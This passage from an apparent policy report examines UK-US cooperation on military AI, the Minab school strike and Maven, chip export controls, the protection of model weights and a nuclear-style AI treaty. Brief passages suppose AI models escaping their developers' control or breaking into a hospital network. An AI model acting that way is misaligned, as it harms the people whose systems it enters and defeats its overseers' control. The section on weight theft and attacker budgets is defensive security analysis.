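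The American crew must also have permission to see the data and send its own back. Each country vets its own people, but a British officer's security clearance does not give access to everything at that level of secrecy, because American officials can mark a document as closed to all foreigners. Officials often classify too much, according to a US Air Force notice described in ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. Feinberg, the Pentagon's second-ranking official, wrote in October 2026 that outdated procedures lead to wrong classifications that "impede interoperability". He ordered a trial of AI tools to help fix this. AI makes the problem worse in one respect, because officials may have to treat a model as secret if it was trained on secret data, even when its answers are harmless.

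Export licensing can stop a system from reaching the partner. In 2024 the US State Department removed the need for a licence for many defence exports to Britain and Australia, provided that the companies were approved and the item was not on a list of excluded technologies. The three governments promised in May 2026 to widen this licence-free trade. But the Commerce Department controls commercial AI models under separate rules, which it used against Fable and Mythos in June. A British planning system that ran on a commercial American model could lose access to that model within hours, even if defence exports between the two countries needed no licence.

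Both crews also need reason to trust the software that identified the vessel. Shared testing is difficult when engineers retrain models in the field, as they did on Salisbury Plain. A model retrained in wet English woodland may do worse in a desert, and test results for the old version do not prove that the new one works. The partners could agree on a short test for every new version, but they would also have to agree on who may reject a version. Suppliers can change too. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that the Pentagon was preparing in September 2026 to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. An ally that had learned the weaknesses of one model would have to learn those of its replacement.

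Finally, the two countries' rules on force have to be compatible. The American captain might be allowed to disable the vessel while the British drone's operators were allowed only to follow it. Ministers in London would want to decide beforehand whether to allow British data to lead directly to an attack. A better data link would give them less time to decide without helping them do so.

### Maven and the Minab strike

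The Maven Smart System, a targeting and intelligence platform built by Palantir, combines data from many sources and helps officers decide what to attack. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), senior American officials said that Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose weapons in the 2026 Iran war. Anthropic's Claude worked with Maven, but accounts of Claude's role differ. The Decoder cites reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times (2026) reported that it did not directly create targets and instead helped officers identify points of interest. The accounts may differ partly in wording, since a point of interest can become a target once an officer approves it.

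On that first day, 28 February, missiles struck a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) gives a death toll of at least 156, including 120 children, while The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gives at least 175. Trump at first blamed Iran without offering evidence. Several news organisations have since confirmed that a preliminary American military investigation found the United States responsible, and satellite images and videos support that finding.

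There is also good evidence that the Americans used outdated intelligence. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Satellite images analysed by Amnesty International and described in Air Force Times show that a dividing wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. The school also had its own website. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on such old data shows a failure to take all the feasible precautions that the laws of war require. This is an advocacy group's legal opinion, and no court has ruled on it.

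It is less certain why nobody corrected the data. According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report, an analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but the note went unread because the military's systems did not share information. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. These remain allegations by unnamed people, although they are reasonably consistent with each other.

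Accounts differ on whether AI contributed to the school strike. In March officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported much the same. Bloomberg later reported that Pentagon investigators had listed over-reliance on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence and old imagery. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* carried Bloomberg's account in October, when the full report was still unpublished. Bloomberg's account deserves somewhat more weight because it draws on a later stage of the inquiry. But officers can rely too much on AI even when it didn't choose the target, and no public evidence shows that Maven or Claude proposed the school.

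Lawfare argues that the fault lay in how the Pentagon selects targets, whether or not it used AI. That is probably right about the school, but faster targeting still gives people less time to notice errors. If officers consider 1,000 targets in a day and the underlying data is right for 99% of them, ten are wrong.

### A British strike on an American recommendation

In an American-led campaign, an American AI system could wrongly identify a clinic in a walled compound as an enemy command post, and a British officer could approve an attack on it by British jets. This scenario is realistic because British forces often fight alongside American ones, and in September 2025 the UK government agreed with Palantir to develop AI tools for planning and targeting.

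British officers could inspect only what the Americans and their suppliers chose to show them, unless an agreement gave them more access. Some kinds of access would be much more useful than others.

| What British officers might ask for | Who holds it | Would it have helped at Minab? |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the newest image of the site | American intelligence agencies | Probably |
| Analysts' notes and warnings | American agencies, perhaps in separate systems | Probably, if the reports are right |
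| Record of what the software recommended and who approved it | The American military | Mainly in a later inquiry |
| The model's weights | Its developer | Probably not |

The most useful items are also the easiest to share. A date reveals little about how a satellite works, whereas a developer would strongly resist handing over model weights. British analysts should also check the site with their own images and people, because a second opinion from the same model would tend to repeat the same mistake.

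Britain would be responsible for the attack under international law, because states are responsible for what their armed forces do. The United States might share that responsibility if it had knowingly helped with an unlawful attack. The British officer who approved the strike would probably not have committed a war crime by making an honest mistake, but Britain could still have broken the law by failing to check the target properly. Neither government could avoid responsibility by blaming the software. AUKUS partners have promised "context-appropriate meaningful human control" of their AI, but an officer has little control over the choice of targets if he or she cannot find out why a building is on the target list.

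British and American legal rules on targeting overlap but are not identical. Britain has ratified Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions and the United States has not. The protocol requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target and, in case of doubt, to presume that a school or house is civilian. The Pentagon added a similar presumption to its own manual in 2023, but it can change the manual without outside approval. The countries differ more on economic targets. American doctrine allows attacks on some industries that sustain an enemy's war effort, such as an oil industry whose exports fund it, while the protocol requires a target to contribute effectively to military action. An American system that ranked targets by American rules might therefore recommend a refinery that British pilots could not lawfully bomb.

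Coalitions have long dealt with differences between members by giving each country an officer who can refuse a mission for its own forces. AI makes this harder by producing targets faster than lawyers can review them, but Britain would need to review only the targets assigned to British forces. If they took 100 of 1,000 targets in a day and each review took one person half an hour, seven people working eight-hour shifts could do the work. There would be time for this review if the target were a building, but not if it might move within minutes. If the Americans would not supply the date of the intelligence behind a target, the British officer should refuse the mission.

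### Deterrence and entanglement

Military AI can deter an attack if it persuades an adversary that the attack would fail or bring unacceptable losses. Britain depends on undersea cables and pipelines that its ships cannot watch continuously, and the P-8A trial suggests that shared software and data could help each aircraft find more. Faster detection also gives commanders more time to decide. The Excalibur firing may have been intended partly for publicity, because a weapon deters only people who know it exists. However, nobody can observe the attacks that deterrence prevents, and none of the published trials tried to measure deterrence.

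Entanglement means being drawn into an ally's war or sharing the blame for its errors. The Iran war gives some evidence that close military ties do not force Britain to join an American offensive. The UK government's *Joint Statement from UK and Australia on the Australia-UK Ministerial Consultations* (2026) describes Britain's part as defensive, including air patrols to protect partners in the region. But ministers still had to send forces to deal with the consequences of a war that the United States and Israel had started. An enemy might also see little difference between bombing it and supplying the data for the bombing.

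Britain can withhold intelligence when it objects to how the United States may use it. In November 2025 CNN reported that Britain had stopped sharing intelligence on suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because it considered American strikes on them unlawful. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, denied the report. Joint AI would make such a refusal less effective. A government can stop sending intelligence at once, but it cannot easily remove what its ally's model has already learned from the data. It may also hesitate to stop if its own forces depend on the same system. Pollard acknowledged part of this problem when he told Parliament that Britain found it harder to secure the "assurance and freedom of action" it needs because AI development was concentrated overseas, UK Defence Journal reported.

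Projects for finding submarines, clearing mines and defending networks offer much of the benefit with less risk of entanglement than joint targeting. But such projects can also support attacks. The undersea project that AUKUS announced in May is meant both to protect cables and to carry out strikes, according to ExecutiveGov's *AUKUS Partners Advance Submarine Program, Launch First Pillar II Signature Project*. Data used to protect a cable can also guide a torpedo. Britain would therefore do better to negotiate conditions on how its partners use its data than to rely on choosing projects that sound defensive. It should do so before the September partnership has a working system, while its own forces would still lose little if it refused to take part.

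## Keeping chips and model weights from rivals

China struggles to obtain advanced chips because only a few companies, all in the United States or friendly countries, can make them or the machines needed to produce them. American export controls have left China with much less compute than the United States, though they have done less to hold back its best models. Model weights are harder to protect because a thief can copy them over a network. Britain adds little to the controls on chips but could do more to protect weights, mainly by sharing intelligence about attempted thefts. It would not need its own copy of any model to do this.

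### Where allies can control the supply of chips

An AI chip begins as a design, usually from an American company such as Nvidia or AMD. Chinese companies can design chips too, such as Huawei's Ascend line, but they have more trouble getting them made.

Chip factories print circuits with light, a process called lithography. Finer patterns let them fit more transistors, the tiny switches that do the arithmetic, into the same area. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. China cannot buy them, so its leading chipmaker, SMIC, uses older machines and prints some layers in several passes, which is slower and costs more. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's best process fits about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as the process TSMC will use for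 Nvidia's newest generation of chips. Epoch AI expects the gap to last until at least 2030.

AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of it, and it is currently China's worst shortage. Epoch AI calculates that with only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output of computing power could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei also smuggled in ten times that year's domestic supply, its output would reach only about 11%.

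The United States therefore needs its allies' help to control the supply. The controls have had gaps. Engineers who took apart Huawei's leading chip of 2025 found processors made by TSMC and memory from the two Korean companies.

Allies that join export controls lose sales. Giambertoni (2026), in *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus*, considers the limits on ASML's exports to China necessary, but warns that the lost revenue leaves less money for research that also benefits American chip companies.

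### How American rules reach foreign goods

Governments mostly control exports from their own territory. The United States also claims authority over some goods that foreigners make abroad using American technology, software or equipment, under its foreign direct product rule. A Taiwanese factory that uses American machines to make an advanced chip for a Chinese customer may need an American licence to ship it, even though the chip never enters the United States. Almost every advanced chip factory has some American equipment, so the rule can cover nearly all of the world's supply of these chips.

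In December 2024 the Commerce Department extended this reach to more foreign-made goods and added controls on high-bandwidth memory, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). The department exempted chipmaking equipment shipped from Japan, the Netherlands and certain other allies, preferring that they run their own controls. Washington can threaten a foreign company with the loss of American parts and customers, but it has few inspectors in Dutch or Japanese ports. A government that resents the rule can also encourage its companies to replace American parts, which would eventually put their products beyond Washington's reach.

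### What Washington has loosened and tightened

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. It relaxed the controls several times in 2025 and early 2026, then tightened them in November 2026.

In July 2025 the US government lifted a recent ban on selling China two chips that Nvidia and AMD had designed for that market, the H20 and the MI308. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* reported that John Moolenaar, who heads a House of Representatives panel on China, objected that the H20 was far better than anything China could make in quantity. He wanted to limit exports to chips just better than China's, however good American chips became. That November the Commerce Department suspended for a year a rule that extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms they own (Federal Register,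 2025).

The most important relaxation concerned Nvidia's H200, which is two generations behind its best chips. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers. The next month the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, put this into a rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which replaced a presumption of refusal with a decision on each application. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions, including independent testing in the United States, checks on buyers, and a cap on sales to China at half the number sold to American customers.

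US officials approved 879,000 chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million companies had asked to ship, according to congressional committee figures reported in The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. Few of those chips had arrived by July. Sales then picked up, and Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from licensed chips in China in the quarter to 25 October. But around 600,000 H200s were still in Hong Kong, pending permission from Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped these shipments but did not explain why.

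Chinese companies had also been renting chips in other countries' data centres. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre in the world that rents more than a certain amount of compute to companies headquartered in China, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The threshold equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model that first shipped in 2022. If a data centre's operator will not show how it checks its customers, the exporter must assume it needs a licence. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

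The same rule abolished the only standing American export control on model weights. The Biden administration had created that control in January 2025 through BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which the Trump administration had said it would not enforce. The department can presumably still restrict a particular model by letter, as it did with Anthropic's in June 2026. A company sending weights to Britain would therefore face fewer written rules than before, but it might still receive such a letter.

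### Whether the controls have slowed China

The best evidence that the controls work is the difference in compute between the United States and China. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its expected output has the processing power of 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute produced since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

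Chinese executives describe the shortage as serious. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the November rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the company's next models, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*. Companies seldom volunteer bad news to shareholders, so his remark deserves some weight.

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that Huawei's weakness is a reason to keep the controls. It calculates that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could make until 2028 or 2029. Even the smaller number Washington approved was large by Chinese standards. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so 879,000 H200s would roughly match everything Huawei will make in 2026.

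The best evidence against the controls is the quality of Chinese models. From 2023 to the end of 2025, they trailed American models by an average of seven months, and never by more than 14, on an index that Epoch AI compiles from many tests. If compute alone determined a model's quality, China should have been further behind, because it has so little. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* concludes that restrictions on chipmaking tools have significantly slowed China's chip industry, but that restrictions on chips have not stopped Chinese laboratories from producing highly competitive models.

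The controls may have helped China in the long run. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) argues that scarcity probably pushed Chinese developers towards more efficient methods, and notes that Chinese chip production sped up after the controls began. Hugging Face has an interest in the subject, because it distributes openly available models, many of them Chinese. But China wanted its own chip industry before 2022, and Beijing's reluctance to let in the H200s suggests it would favour domestic chips even if Washington sold freely.

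Neither side can assume that Chinese developers built their models without American chips. The models are better evidence that the export controls leaked than that compute does not matter. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports a think tank's estimate that chips rented abroad could provide another quarter by the end of 2026. Researchers have also found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models which suggest that developers trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The United States has never allowed those chips to be sold to China, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

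The comparison is also complicated by money, because Chinese AI companies have less of it and would have bought fewer chips than their American rivals under any rules. In written testimony to a congressional committee, Kyle Chan named limited capital as well as limited compute among the constraints on Chinese companies. Epoch AI puts the AI revenue of China's six leading AI firms at about a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined.

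The controls on machines and memory have probably slowed Chinese chipmaking by years. Their effect on the American lead in models is much less certain and may be only a few months. Chips also determine how many copies of a model a country can run at once. If military or economic power depends on that number, as in Amodei's "country of geniuses", a country with a tenth of its rival's compute is at a severe disadvantage even if its model is almost as good.

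Any advantage from keeping chips and model weights from rivals is temporary. Sytsma (2026) points out in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* that once one developer has demonstrated a capability, reproducing it becomes cheaper as hardware and methods improve, so more and more countries and groups can afford it.

### Pax Silica and Britain's part in it

Pax Silica is an American-led group of countries that aims to secure the supplies AI depends on, including minerals, energy, chips and data centres. Britain signed its declaration at the launch in December 2025, along with the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). The Netherlands had joined by June 2026, and by August there were 25 signatories. A list of members in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) does not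 include Taiwan, whose factories matter most to the supply of chips.

Britain does not appear to have announced any money or project for the group. Besides Arm's chip designs, it can offer mostly rules it already had. Since 2024 Britain has required licences to export some advanced semiconductor and quantum technology. In 2022 ministers ordered the Chinese-owned company Nexperia to sell most of Britain's largest chip factory, in Newport, although the factory did not make AI chips. These measures close off some ways round the controls, but they do not give Britain power over any step that China cannot do without.

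Critics of Pax Silica mainly object that it binds its members to American policy. In June 2026, 35 countries signed a separate declaration on AI under the initiative. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises the declaration as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. If a signatory later proposed compulsory testing of models, American officials could accuse it of breaking that commitment.

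Membership of Pax Silica has also brought little protection from US rules. Singapore signed at the launch, yet the November rule put it among the countries that need licences for advanced chips. Israel signed too, but its chip designers cannot obtain the "authorized" status that makes it easier for factories to ship their chips. British designers are still eligible for that status, but because of the country group US regulations put Britain in, not because of Pax Silica.

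The criticism is weaker on legal grounds, because declarations seldom bind anyone, and the European Union signed in June while keeping its AI Act. American export rules would also apply to British companies' products even if Britain had stayed out. Joining does Britain little harm as long as ministers do not treat the declaration as a reason to avoid regulating. Membership would be more useful if it included a right to comment on new export rules before they took effect, which Britain could reasonably request. Giambertoni considers European wariness of depending on America a legitimate response to an unequal relationship, and the treatment of Singapore and Israel supports that view.

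### Five levels of protection for model weights

Chip controls lose much of their value if a rival can steal the finished model. A model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte if each weight needs one byte. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a thief could copy it in a little over two hours. If the developer limited traffic out of its servers to a hundredth of that speed, the copy would take more than nine days, giving staff far longer to notice. The thief would still need chips to run the model, so chip controls also limit the damage from a theft.

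RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues, defined five security levels by the kind of attacker each should be able to stop.

| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's rough budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees | $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | $10 million |
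| 5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states | $1 billion |

To reach the third level, a developer would keep its weights on a few closely guarded systems and sharply cut the number of employees who can read them. The fifth level would require isolated networks and specialised hardware. Nevo and colleagues did not think any company could reach it yet, and expected companies to need help from national security agencies to do so.

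Developers publish too little for outsiders to place them on this scale with confidence. The protections Anthropic adopted in May 2025 were meant to stop criminals and most other attackers, but not states that specifically targeted the company. That puts the protections nearest to the third level. AISI's former chief scientist warned that companies could not keep out a hostile state, which suggests that none has reached the fifth. The scale also predates models that hack as well as Mythos Preview. A gang with such a model might now carry out attacks that once required a much larger budget.

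Guarding the weights does not prevent distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers distillation as one way Chinese companies could make up for having less compute. A customer can attempt it without breaking into anything, so the original model's developer has to look for suspicious patterns of use and close the accounts.

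### Making companies protect their weights

Competition gives developers reasons to put off expensive security work. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studied seven American systems for enforcing security standards in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It found that a system works less well if it lacks a capable organisation in charge, clear requirements, checks on compliance, or penalties.

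Mitch and colleagues then compared four approaches to AI security. Congress could require developers of high-risk models to meet security standards, backed by inspections and the power to suspend their operations. The government could buy only from developers that met its standards. Companies could set up their own certification scheme, or they could regulate themselves with some official help. Mitch and colleagues judge that a legal requirement offers the best chance of stopping state attackers but would cost companies the most. Self-regulation would cost the least but leave protection uneven.

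A purely American law would be awkward to enforce at Google DeepMind's London headquarters, because American regulators could set conditions for Google but would need British permission to inspect the site. The two governments could agree on one set of requirements for every site where staff can access frontier model weights. Each government would inspect the sites on its own territory and share the results with the other. Britain would need a new law to make this compulsory.

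The government can give developers some help without passing a law. Mitch and colleagues suggest that it share intelligence with them, test their defences by trying to break in, and give them access to official staff vetting. Britain could contribute to all three, because its intelligence agencies may see preparations for an attack that American ones miss.

### Whether sharing with an ally makes theft less likely

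Closer cooperation can make AI more or less secure, depending on what the two countries share. Suppose an American developer faces a 10% chance each year that someone steals its model weights, and it places a second copy at a British site with a 5% annual chance of theft. If the two risks are independent, the annual chance of theft from at least one site rises to 14.5%, even though the British site is safer.

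Pooled intelligence could reverse this. If warnings from both countries' agencies cut the risk at each site by about a third, the total would return to 10%. But the allies could exchange the same warnings without making a second copy, which would lower the risk to about 7%. Better warning is therefore a good reason to share intelligence, but not to share weights.

The wartime atomic bomb project shows both effects. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist whom British officials had cleared, went to Los Alamos with the British team and passed details of the bomb to the Soviet Union. American and British codebreakers later exposed him by working together on Soviet messages. He confessed in January 1950, after the Soviet Union had tested a bomb.

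Britain can do most of what it wants without holding the weights of frontier models. AISI, for example, can test models on developers' own servers. A copy in Britain would be easier to justify as a fallback for public services, and an older model would often be good enough for that. The theft of an older model would also do less harm, because rivals would probably already have models as capable.

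## A bilateral treaty modelled on nuclear cooperation

Britain and the United States pooled their atomic research during the Second World War. Congress ended the exchange in 1946, and the two governments restored it by treaty in 1958, after Britain had built its own bomb. A similar treaty on AI could give British testers a firmer claim to access to American models and set rules for protecting secrets and sharing warnings. It would be harder to carry out than the nuclear treaty because companies, not governments, own the models.

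### The wartime bargain

In 1941 Britain was ahead in atomic bomb research, and a committee of its scientists had set out in detail how to build a uranium bomb. President Franklin Roosevelt proposed a joint project, but the British thought they led in the science and showed no enthusiasm, according to Brown in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*. A year later the American effort had grown into the Manhattan Project, while Britain could not find the steel or skilled workers for even a pilot plant, and the minister in charge was calling its early research "a dwindling asset".

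Roosevelt and Winston Churchill approved the *Quebec Agreement* (1943) that August, on terms that reflected Britain's weaker position:

- Neither country would use the bomb against the other, or against anyone else without the other's consent.
- Neither would give information about the project to third parties without the other's consent.
- The president would decide what share Britain received of any industrial benefits after the war.
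- A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would agree the programme of work, allocate scarce materials and settle questions about what the agreement meant.

Scientists working on the same problem would exchange information fully, but the committee had to approve separate arrangements for the design and operation of large plants, which Britain would need after the war. The agreement had no expiry date and no procedure for leaving. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill also agreed that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat until both governments decided to end it. Brown reports that Roosevelt told nobody in his administration, and the promise was not kept.

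### How Britain lost access

In November 1945 President Harry Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed a statement calling for "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, soon argued that Britain had given up its own atomic projects during the war and was entitled to help with the plants it planned to build. Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science, according to Arneson's State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*. American officials also worried about helping to build plutonium reactors in a country so exposed to attack.

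Congress then passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, usually called the McMahon Act after the senator who introduced it. The Act prohibited exchanging information with other countries about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. It also created a category of "restricted data", which covered civilian nuclear power as well as weapons. Anyone who disclosed such data to help a foreign country faced up to 20 years in prison, and a court could impose the death penalty if the aim was to injure the United States.

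A later treaty approved by the Senate, or a later agreement approved by Congress, would override the Act's restrictions. The wartime agreements met neither condition, because two leaders had made them in secret before the Act existed. Today's memoranda on testing AI models would be no better protected against a new American law.

Britain still had uranium ore that the United States wanted. From July 1946 the two countries split new ore equally, and stocks piled up in Britain while the American programme ran short. In January 1948 they made a new arrangement, the *modus vivendi*, which gave the United States most of the ore and cancelled the Quebec Agreement, including the British veto on using the bomb. In return, the United States would exchange information in nine areas as far as its law allowed. Arneson acknowledged that in practice it shared less than Britain wanted. The exposure of the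 spy Klaus Fuchs two years later ended what little chance remained of a joint programme.

Britain had given the Americans ore they needed immediately in return for cooperation they could later limit. It could make the same mistake with AI by offering AISI's expertise or public data in exchange for access that the US government could later withhold.

### What the 1958 treaty requires

Britain secretly decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in October 1952, but it had to wait almost six more years for a full exchange with the United States. In October 1957, three weeks after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, President Dwight Eisenhower promised in the *Declaration of Common Purpose* (1957) to ask Congress to amend the Act. By the following June, the two governments were planning for their experts to start talks before the amendment became law, according to Dale's *Memorandum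 of Conversation*. The amendment became law on 2 July 1958, and the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement the next day.

The UK Government's *Agreement for Co-operation on the Uses of Atomic Energy* (1958) commits the two countries to less than its reputation suggests. Each shares classified information that both consider necessary for purposes such as defence planning, training and judging what enemies can do. Each also shares information about weapons when it decides, after consultation, that the other needs it to improve its own weapons. But either government can refuse any exchange it considers an unreasonable risk to its security. The treaty rules out the transfer of complete atomic weapons, although it did let an American supplier sell Britain one complete submarine reactor plant, with fuel for ten years.

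Britain did not regain its veto. According to *A matter of joint decision*, a separate agreement that June set out how the two governments would consult before using American nuclear forces based in Britain, or British forces armed with American warheads.

Most of the treaty had no expiry date, although accounts often describe it as extended indefinitely in 2024. The Ministry of Defence's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement* explains that only the article on transferring materials and equipment needed regular renewal, and that the two governments agreed to make it permanent. Seven MPs called for a debate because they thought the extension broke the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *UK, U.S. Seek Indefinite Extension of Nuclear Cooperation Pact*. The ministry's memorandum, published before the MPs' request, had described cooperation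 under the agreement as consistent with the Non-Proliferation Treaty and pointed out that the agreement did not provide for the transfer of nuclear weapons.

Although the treaty is permanent, either country can still end the exchange of information at fixed points. The original text allows this after ten years and then every five, with a year's notice, which would make August 2028 the next opportunity. The treaty makes the exchange legal but does not fix how much the two countries share, and either can refuse individual exchanges at any time. *The Shifting Dynamics of UK-US Nuclear Weapons Cooperation* (2024) points out that the amount of cooperation has varied since 1958, which this freedom to refuse may help explain.

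### Why the United States relented

The wording of American law supports the view that Britain regained access by building its own bomb. Under the 1958 amendment, which survives in the U.S. Code's *Access to Restricted Data*, the president may share weapons data only if the country receiving it has made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons and needs the data to improve them. The Press' *New Atom Weapons* (1957) reported that American officials expected to learn something in return, and admitted that some British atomic scientists were as good as any in their field. But Britain had already made substantial progress by 1952, so its capability does not explain why Congress acted in 1958.

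Sputnik explains the timing better. It made American defence officials feel vulnerable, and Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, wrote to Eisenhower within days suggesting that the two countries pool their efforts against the Soviet Union. The first Soviet atomic test in 1949 had also alarmed Washington, but no agreement followed. An alarmed government may share more with its allies or guard its secrets more closely.

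Trust between the leaders also made a difference. Eisenhower and Macmillan had been friends since the war, and in *Letter From President Eisenhower to Prime Minister Macmillan*, Eisenhower described himself as a long-standing advocate of closer ties. But he had been in office since 1953 without achieving much for Britain. Canada had been a partner in the wartime project and later signed an agreement whose opening article, in the text published by the Government of Canada, is almost identical to Britain's. American law did not allow Canada the same weapons data, however, because it had not built a bomb. France got no comparable treaty even after it built a bomb in 1960. The evidence best fits the explanation that Britain's bomb made it eligible and Sputnik persuaded Congress to act, after distrust over the spy cases had helped to delay a deal.

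Each explanation implies a different AI strategy for Britain. If capability mattered most, Britain should build something that the United States lacks. It can't afford to match American frontier models, but AISI's testing expertise is the nearest thing it has to "substantial progress". British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* similarly argues that Britain needs leverage because it can no longer assume access to American models. Like early bomb research, this expertise would lose value if others caught up before Britain made a deal.

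If trust mattered most, Britain's priority would be security. One leak of an American model's weaknesses from AISI could damage trust as much as Fuchs's spying did, so Britain should spend more on vetting and secure computers before asking for greater access. It should also get promises written into law, because a friendship between leaders ends when one of them leaves office.

If the Soviet threat mattered most, Britain should present itself as a useful ally against China and keep a draft agreement ready for the next crisis. The LessWrong forum post *how can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* recommends that countries such as Britain help the United States compete with China in return for continued access to frontier AI. But if people come to see AI itself as the greater threat, the useful partners may be different. *The Coalition* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,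 is modelled on former enemies joining forces against an urgent common danger, which for AI would mean including China.

Britain can both prepare for a crisis and strengthen AISI, and the 1958 precedent is a reason to do both. Macmillan's letter worked partly because Britain already had a nuclear programme worth joining.

### An illustrative AI treaty

The terms below illustrate what an AI version might contain. No government has proposed them, though several are based on the nuclear agreements or the 2025 technology memorandum published by the White House.

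| Clause | Illustrative terms | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | AISI and CAISI share what both consider necessary to test frontier models, prepare defences and judge what hostile states can do with AI | 1958 treaty, Article II |
| Access to models | Each government authorises developers to let the other's institute test a model, on the developer's servers, before outsiders can use it. A minister who blocks a test must give written reasons within seven days | Authorising private suppliers follows Article III; the rest is new |
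| Exchange of staff | Each institute hosts up to ten vetted specialists from the other, and export rules treat them as the host's own staff | The 2025 memorandum plans exchanges; the details are new |
| Protection of secrets | Security standards may rise but not fall below those in force when the treaty begins. Neither institute copies model weights | Article VI; the ban on copying is new |
| Third parties | Neither government passes on the other's information without permission, except to give an urgent warning that omits how to carry out an attack | Article VII; the exception is new |
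| Dangerous capabilities | Each government tells the other within 72 hours if it concludes that a model could seriously help attackers or has escaped its developer's control | New |
| Disputes | A joint committee has 14 days to settle a dispute, and then ministers have another 14. Neither government can take the other to court | The committee follows Quebec; the 2024 amendment relies on consultation; the deadlines are new |
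| Withdrawal | Either government can leave on a year's notice, and both must keep protecting the secrets they received | Adapted from Article XII, as amended in 2024 |

The UK Government's *Amendment to the Agreement for Cooperation on the Uses of Atomic Energy* (2024) commits the UK and the US to settle disagreements by consultation and to keep protecting each other's information if the treaty ends.

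Without the exception for urgent warnings, the nuclear rule could do harm when applied to AI. Suppose CAISI told AISI that an American model had broken into a hospital network in Australia. Under the nuclear rule, British officials could not warn Australia until Washington agreed. The exception would let them name the hospital and the weakness that needed repair without revealing how the model had exploited it.

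Under the access clause, Washington could still have refused AISI the models it missed in September 2026, but a minister would have had to refuse openly and explain why. Britain might prefer an absolute right of access, but no American president is likely to give up the power to protect the country's most sensitive technology, and the nuclear treaty does not require that.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

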